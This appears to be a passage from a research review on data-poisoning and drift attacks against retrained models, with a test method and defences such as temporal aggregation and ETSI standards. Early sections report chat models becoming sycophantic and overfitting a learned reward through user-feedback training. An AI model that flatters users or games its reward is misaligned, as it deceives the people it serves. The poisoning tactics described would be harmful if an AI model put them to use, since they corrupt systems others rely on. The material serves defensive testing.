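In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, because the updated model was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Hillel and colleagues cite this episode as one of the risks people noticed as they paid more attention to models that learn from user feedback.

Nie and colleagues connect a finding of their own to the same problem. They trained models to predict users' reactions, such as a thumbs up or a reply within ten minutes. Predicted thumbs up and predicted replies broadly agreed with the annotators' preferences, so the signals were not worthless. But Nie and colleagues concluded that they were unfit for direct optimisation, in which the chat model learns to produce whatever earns the highest predicted rating. They give four reasons:

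- Users often ignored a useful clarifying question and rated only the final answer, so the predictor favoured long answers over questions.
- Users tended to give a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, when thanks and good wishes are common, so the predictor learned to reward flattery.
- The ratio of positive to negative ratings varied between kinds of conversation, such as romantic role play and image requests, so the predictor could score the kind of conversation instead of the quality of the answer.
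- A user who was already pleased or annoyed by earlier messages carried that mood into the rating of the latest one.

The second reason explains how honest ratings could make a model sycophantic. However, it comes from Meta's users and does not show how much ratings contributed to the change in GPT-4o. It also reflects a habit shared by many people, so an attacker with a few hundred ratings cannot assume the same influence unless those ratings all concern a narrow subject on which few others give feedback.

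The twelfth version of Meta's chat model shows how training on a learned score can go wrong in production. On users' conversations, the training reward model scored the new version's answers above the old version's 70.7% of the time, a far higher rate than for most successful versions. On conversations that Meta collected internally, the rate was only 43.7%. When real users tried the new version, depth of engagement fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, in which the chat model learned to produce answers that scored well but that people did not like. They now treat win rates above 65% as a warning. This is weaker evidence about ratings in particular, because most of the reward came from annotators' preferences.

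The same report describes another way conversations can change a model, even without ratings. The researchers removed all emojis from answers before the reward model scored them, so emojis could not affect the scores. The average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. Nie and colleagues attribute this to the chat model copying and amplifying the style of earlier messages in the training prompts. Filtering out suspicious ratings would therefore not remove every influence users have on later versions, although nobody has shown that an attacker could use this effect to do serious harm.

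### What practitioners know

Surveys of the people who build and protect these systems mostly measure awareness. In the first of two studies in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 professionals in security and machine learning. Concern about attacks on models was related to a background in security on both measures of background they used (p = 0.017 and 0.035). Its relation to a background in machine learning did not reach the usual 0.05 threshold on either measure (p = 0.101 and 0.056).

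With only 12 participants, this is weak evidence at most. The difference between 0.035 and 0.056 is too small to show that a security background matters more, and a few different answers could have reversed the pattern. The researchers recruited people through a conference for women in cybersecurity and a university's alumni network, so the participants may know more about security than most developers do. Of the eight who had worked with neural networks, seven had used convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition, but only four thought that such networks could have security problems.

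In the second study, researchers built two hacking exercises in which players poison a model's training data, then surveyed Carnegie Mellon University students who had tried them. They found that the exercises aroused interest in such attacks. This finding is useful for teaching, but it cannot be compared directly with the professionals' responses, because the professionals answered different questions.

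The earlier studies that Kakkad and colleagues summarise had more participants. Kumar and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations and found that most machine-learning engineers and incident responders lacked the skills to secure their models. Boenisch and colleagues studied 72 participants and concluded that practitioners knew little about security and privacy threats because their work put functionality first. Mink and colleagues found in 21 interviews that a lack of exposure to such attacks, and to the tools for studying them, kept awareness low. Bieringer and colleagues, who studied smaller companies, found that some practitioners did not clearly distinguish attacks on models from ordinary security problems.

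These findings suggest that many teams would not recognise poisoning, though none of them measures how often it occurs. If a spam filter gets worse after retraining, an engineer who has never heard of false reports will probably look for a software fault or a change in the mail.

### Why few reports are weak evidence of safety

An attack becomes public only if someone notices the damage, traces it to injected data and decides to publish. Suppose operators notice 30% of successful attacks, trace half of those to an attacker and publish one in ten of the cases they trace. Only 1.5% of attacks would then become public. If an outsider put the chance of an attack on a certain company at 10%, a year without a report should lower that estimate only to 9.9%. (These rates are invented, but the estimate would barely move for any set of rates with so small a product.)

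Tracing a change in a model to particular users requires records that many operators may not keep: who submitted each rating or file, which submissions entered each training run, and which version of the model gave each answer. A drift alarm alone provides none of these. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, a position paper, lists manipulated feedback among the threats that operators should log, and warns that attackers may also tamper with the monitoring data. It argues that the lack of dedicated monitoring and incident response is a main obstacle to using language models safely. Faults in ordinary software usually produce clear symptoms, while attacks on language models tend to cause failures that depend on context and leave no standard trace. The paper does not measure how many companies keep adequate logs.

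Companies that do trace an attack have reasons not to disclose it. Bursztein advises operators to give attackers as little feedback as possible and to delay any they do give. Publishing which false reports changed a filter, and by how much, would give spammers useful feedback. His own description of Gmail's defences ends with "a few other secret techniques". A company may also fear damage to its reputation or compensation claims from customers.

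There are also reasons to think successful attacks really are uncommon. NIST considers poisoning difficult because it requires control over training, and attackers often have easier options. In another case that NIST describes, researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. They found 100 that attackers had altered to deceive it, using simple tricks such as cropping and blurring images. Someone who can get past a detector this way has little reason to spend weeks trying to change what it learns.

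But how difficult an attack is depends on the system. The people who targeted Tay, Gmail and VirusTotal used the same chat window, report button and upload page as everyone else, so they did not need to break into anything. They also relied on volume rather than the carefully optimised examples used in most experiments. These three cases are weak evidence of how often such attacks succeed, because all of them were conspicuous enough to be noticed. A slow attack on a company that keeps few records would be much less likely to appear in any catalogue.

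## How to test for a drift attack and measure it

None of the public reports on the VirusTotal, Tay and Gmail attacks compares the attacked system with a copy that never received the injected data. Operators can make this comparison before an attack by replaying recorded data through copies of their own system and injecting poisoned data into some of them. Using copies also keeps the poisoned data away from real users.

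### The steps of a test

1. Fix the update schedule: how often the system updates, which data each update uses, and whether training starts from scratch or from the current model.
2. State what the attacker knows and controls, including the injection fraction and whether the attacker chooses the labels.
3. Set aside clean evaluation data with checked labels, and keep them out of every update.
4. Run several updates with injected data.
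5. Stop the injection and keep updating on ordinary data.
6. After each update, test the system on the evaluation data with updating switched off. Continue until it recovers or the test reaches a limit set in advance.

A test that covers only one update can badly understate the damage. Suppose a company retrains from scratch every week on the latest ten weeks of data, and an attacker supplies 5% of each new week. Injected examples make up 0.5% of the first training set and don't reach 5% until the tenth. If the attacker then stops, the last injected examples leave the training set ten updates later. Testing this case needs about 20 updates, ten with injection and ten without.

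If a drift detector triggers retraining, the tester can apply the same trigger rule to every copy but can't set the retraining dates. The copies may then retrain at different times, and the tester should record when each one does, because a change in timing may be part of the attack's effect.

Testers can draw a random evaluation sample from each period's recorded data before they add the poison. A single evaluation set from before the test would contain none of the new kinds of input that arrive later. Testers should not use these samples for anything that shapes the system, even indirectly, such as choosing an alarm threshold. Where labels arrive late, as in fraud detection, it helps to replay data old enough for the labels to be final.

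Recorded data may already contain poison from a real attack that nobody noticed. The test then measures only what the new injection adds.

### Control arms

An attacked copy alone cannot show why its performance fell. A sound test runs at least three copies, or arms, that start from the same model and receive the same ordinary data in the same order. The accuracies in this table are hypothetical:

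| Arm | Extra data | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy when injection stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean retraining | None | 94% | 91% |
| Random injection | Randomly chosen examples | 94% | 90.5% |
| Crafted injection | The same number of crafted examples | 94% | 82% |

The crafted arm lost 12 points. The clean arm lost 3 points from natural drift, since it had no attacker. The random arm lost 3.5, so adding that volume of data accounts for another 0.5. The remaining 8.5 points come from the crafting, though a tester with no control arms would attribute all 12 to the attacker.

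The result depends on how the random examples are labelled. If the crafted examples have wrong labels and the random ones have correct labels, the 8.5 points include the effect of the wrong labels as well as the effect of the choice of examples. Giving the random arm the same number of wrong labels would separate the two. Wrong labels can matter a lot, since randomly flipped labels alone ruined two of the learners in the experiments on device traffic.

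The split also depends on the drift during the test. An attack may succeed only because the model is already adapting to something new. To check, testers can shuffle the dates of the ordinary data to remove the trend, then rerun the clean and crafted arms.

Small differences may be due to chance. Suppose the tester runs each arm with five random seeds, and accuracy typically varies by 0.4 points between seeds. The standard error of the difference between two arms is then 0.4 × √(2/5), or about 0.25 points. The crafting effect of 8.5 points is far larger than this, but the volume effect of 0.5 points is only two standard errors and could be due to chance. The evaluation set must also be large enough. With 1,000 examples, an accuracy of 91% has a standard error of 0.9 points, although comparisons between arms are more precise than this when every arm uses the same examples.

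### What to report over time

The final accuracies don't show when the damage began or how long it lasted. The next table extends the hypothetical example to eight updates, with injection during the first four. The gap is the clean arm's accuracy minus the crafted arm's.

| Update | Clean | Random | Crafted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.5% | 93.3% | 93.0% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 92.5% | 92.2% | 90.0% | 2.5 |
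| 3 | 91.5% | 91.1% | 86.0% | 5.5 |
| 4 (injection stops) | 91.0% | 90.5% | 82.0% | 9.0 |
| 5 | 91.0% | 90.7% | 86.0% | 5.0 |
| 6 | 91.0% | 90.9% | 89.0% | 2.0 |
| 7 | 91.0% | 91.0% | 90.2% | 0.8 |
| 8 | 91.0% | 91.0% | 90.5% | 0.5 |

Peak loss is the largest gap, here 9 points. Cumulative loss is the sum of the gaps, here 25.8 points. If the system makes 100,000 decisions between updates, that is about 25,800 extra mistakes, provided the evaluation data resemble the real traffic. The two measures can rank attacks differently. An attack that kept accuracy two points below the clean arm for 20 updates would have a peak loss of 2 points but a cumulative loss of 40 points.

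The other two measures need a threshold for harm, which the tester should set in advance and above the usual difference between two clean runs. With a threshold of one point, harm begins at the second update. Recovery time is the number of updates from the end of the injection until the gap falls below the threshold and stays there, which here is three. If the gap does not do so during the test, the tester can report only that the system did not recover in that time.

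Results for each seed should accompany the averages. If one run in five loses 40 points and the other four lose nothing, the average loss is 8 points, which doesn't match any of the runs.

The same measures work for all four kinds of damage, with the gap in accuracy replaced by a gap in calibration error, explanation distance or certified radius for the other three. Each kind needs its own recovery time, because a model may regain its accuracy while its confidence is still unreliable. Testers can also report attacker effort as the number of examples injected before the gap first crosses the threshold.

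### Earliness and duration

The injection fraction describes the size of an attack but not its timing. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, propose two measures based on the date when each example became available for collection. Earliness is how long before the end of data collection the poisoning began, and duration is how long it lasted:

earliness = end of collection − date of first poisoned example + 1

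duration = date of last poisoned example − date of first poisoned example + 1.

If a company collects data through December and an attacker poisons it from March through May, the attack's earliness is ten months and its duration is three. Examples the attacker removes also count as poisoned, since an attacker may block other people's uploads. Duration includes any gaps between poisoned examples, so two poisoned examples exactly a year apart count as a 13-month attack.

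Wang and Feizi measure time because the number of poisoned examples is often a poor limit on an attacker. Defences may tolerate poison in only 0.1% of a dataset or less, while someone who posts on the internet or opens several accounts can always add more. But nobody can go back and start an attack earlier. Wang and Feizi's guarantees therefore put no limit on the number of poisoned examples.

This works only if attackers cannot backdate examples. They may choose when to submit an example, and may even block a genuine one and submit it again later. An operator who doesn't trust the dates on outside sources can use the date when its own system first received each example.

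The measures are less informative about attackers who never stop. If a group of spammers files false reports regularly for years, the attack lasts longer than any limit a defender could plausibly assume.

### The monthly benchmark

Wang and Feizi test models on 191,939 headlines that the news site HuffPost published between February 2012 and December 2017. The model must assign each headline to one of 41 categories, such as politics or travel. The benchmark simulates a company updating its model every month. The model classifies each month's headlines after training only on earlier months. The first 36 of the 71 months serve only as training data, which leaves 91,329 headlines for testing.

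The score is the robust fraction:

(headlines that the model classifies correctly under every attack within the time limit)/(all test headlines).

This measure is ordinary clean accuracy when the limit is zero. If the limit is six months, a headline counts as correct only if no attack lasting six months or less could make the model get it wrong.

The data also contain strong natural drift, as a comparison of two training histories shows. These models had no defence against poisoning.

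| Category | Trained on the latest month | Trained on the latest 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| All | 54.1% | 53.2% |
| World news | 59.0% | 25.6% |
| Politics | 62.1% | 54.0% |
| Travel | 52.3% | 62.3% |
| College | 42.3% | 57.3% |

Older data helped on travel and college headlines but hurt badly on world news. The overall figures barely differ, so an operator looking only at them would miss how much the choice of training history matters.

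### How temporal aggregation gives guarantees

Wang and Feizi's defence, temporal aggregation, limits how many models any one period of data can influence. Each month, the operator trains one new classifier on the latest n months of data. The latest k classifiers then vote on every headline.

Suppose each classifier trains on a single month (n = 1) and 24 classifiers vote (k = 24). If an attack began eight months before the end of collection, it can have affected only the latest eight classifiers. The other 16 are clean. In the worst case, all eight affected classifiers vote for the same wrong category, so the answer is safe if

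votes for the leading category ≥ votes for any other category + 8,

counting only the 16 clean votes. (The lead must be one vote larger if the rule for breaking ties favours the other category.) If 13 clean classifiers vote for politics and three for travel, the attacker can raise travel only to 11, and politics still wins. With a clean vote of 11 to five, the attacker could raise travel to 13 and change the answer.

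Robustness to attacks of limited duration is harder to guarantee, because such an attack could have happened at any time in the past two years. Each month of data is also used by n classifiers, where n is the number of months each one trains on, so an attack lasting τ months can affect up to τ + n − 1 of them. With n = 12, a single poisoned month can affect 12 of the 24 votes. Short training periods therefore gave much better protection against these attacks.

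With n = 1 and k = 24, Wang and Feizi report guarantees for a sizable share of headlines against attacks that began as much as 8 to 11 months ahead, or that lasted as long as 6 to 9 months. Accuracy fell only slightly. The operator still trains one model per month, and voting can add little overhead if all the classifiers share a pre-trained language model and differ only in a final layer. The guarantee doesn't cover poison in that shared model, which could affect every vote.

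Wang and Feizi calculated these results from the votes of classifiers trained on data they assumed to be clean, and did not run an attack. The calculation also works if the data are already poisoned. For each answer, an operator can calculate the minimum time a past attack would have needed to change it.

The voting rule treats poisoned data and real changes alike. If the correct category for some kind of headline changes, the classifiers trained before the change keep voting for the old one, and with 24 monthly votes they could outnumber the new ones for about a year. The damage from an attack can also linger because the affected classifiers keep voting. Under the voting rule, the last of them leaves the vote n + k − 1 updates after the last poisoned month, or 24 updates here, although the answers usually recover sooner.

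### What standards and risk methods require

Existing standards cover many parts of a drift-attack test but don't describe the test itself. *Security Testing of AI* (2024), a technical report from the European standards organisation ETSI, says in its introduction that the security of a self-learning system can degrade while it runs, and that security testing should extend to the data used for training or continuous learning. But the report's techniques, including FGSM and SPSA, produce inputs for a finished model, and none injects data over several updates.

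In differential testing, the technique closest to a control arm, the tester gives the same inputs to the system and to a reference system and treats any disagreement as a possible fault. ETSI warns that errors in the reference can mislead the tester. In a drift-attack test, the clean arm is the reference, and its errors matter less because the tester compares error rates rather than single answers.

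ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) is a European standard, which national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt. It uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations:

| Topic | Shall | Should |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Analyse threats and manage the risks | Include data poisoning in the analysis |
| New data | Repeat data checks when revising a model after user feedback or continuous learning | – |
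| Public training data | Document where the data came from and how the developer obtained them | Record the source and the date and time of collection |
| Updates | Test a system before release | Treat a major update as a new version and test it again |
| Monitoring | Log what the system and its users do | Check logs for signs of drift or poisoning, and watch for sudden or gradual changes in performance |
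| Recovery | Create, test and maintain a recovery plan | Make sure a known good state can be restored |

An operator could follow every line of this table and still not know how much injected data would damage its model. The standard specifies no injection fraction, number of updates, control arm or measure of recovery, and leaves the method of checking conformity to a companion document. The rule on major updates might also never lead the operator to repeat the security test, because a drift attack can work through 20 small weekly retrainings, none of which counts as major.

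In January 2026, ETSI (2026) announced a specification for continuous assessment, on the grounds that one-off audits are no longer enough for systems that keep retraining. One of its worked examples describes a sales-forecasting model whose population stability index reaches 0.27, above a limit of 0.20, for three days in a row. The planned correction is to retrain the model on recent data and update its feature scaling. The example includes no check for injected data before retraining.

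*FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) uses a questionnaire to estimate the risk of many attacks. The questions relevant to drift attacks cover how easily a given attacker could tamper with the training data or labels, how thoroughly the operator checks the data, how often it retrains the model, whether it retrains from scratch, and whether it runs A/B tests. The method multiplies the scores for the conditions an attack needs, rescales the product, and combines it with the severity of the harm and a success rate to give a risk score from 0 to 10.

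The success rate comes from published papers on similar systems, not from a test of the operator's own system. Shapira and colleagues used a language model to extract these rates, and a manual check of 50 records gave an average accuracy score of 0.8. Attacks on availability, the category that includes general loss of accuracy, make up only 4% of the records. A score for a drift attack on a fraud detector may therefore rest on a few experiments with different kinds of systems. The operator still has to test the system, but the score can help them decide which attack to test first.

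### Testing the safeguards

The same test can measure whether a safeguard is worth its cost. The tester adds two arms, one with crafted data and the safeguard, and one with clean data and the safeguard. Suppose the safeguard raises accuracy in the crafted arm from 82% to 88% but lowers it in the clean arm from 91% to 90%. It saves six points during an attack and costs one point the rest of the time. If all mistakes are equally costly, it pays only if attacks affect more than one period in seven. (These figures are hypothetical too.)

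A test of a limit on how much each source can contribute should state how many accounts the attacker has, and try more than one number. If a company accepts at most 20 examples per account each week, an attacker who wants to inject 500 in a week needs 25 accounts. ETSI requires developers who open a programming interface to outsiders to guard against attacks through it, and gives the example of limiting the rate of requests, which makes it harder to poison a model quickly. An attacker can respond by spreading the same number of examples over more time, so a test that ends after a few updates would make such a limit look more effective than it is.

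Holding back new data for 30 days only delays the attack by 30 days unless labels arrive or someone checks the data in the meantime, so the test has to imitate those checks and their delays. The number of updates until harm will rise even if the checks catch nothing. Peak loss and cumulative loss are better measures because they fall only if some of the poison never reaches the model. The clean arm shows how much performance the model loses by training on older data, which could be a lot for a subject like world news.

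Data provenance records show where each example came from and when it arrived. ETSI recommends keeping them partly because developers tend to discover poisoned data only after training, if at all, and then need to find out whether a reported attack reached their datasets. Operators can test their records with a drill in which a tester gives investigators one injected example and asks them to find the rest. The results should include the share of the injected examples they found, how long they took, and how much clean data they removed by mistake.

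Rollback (restoring an earlier version of the system) works only if that version predates the attack. An operator who keeps the last four weekly versions has no clean one left if the attack began ten weeks ago. Operators therefore need to keep versions from before the earliest attack they want to be able to recover from. The restored version must include everything the system stores, not just the model's parameters.

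The old version also won't reflect any natural drift since then, so the operator usually has to retrain it. If the poison is still in the archive, retraining brings the damage back. The test should therefore follow the system through several updates after the rollback and compare its recovery time with that of a copy that kept training on clean data. In the example above, that copy needed three updates to recover, so a rollback that takes longer would not be worth doing.
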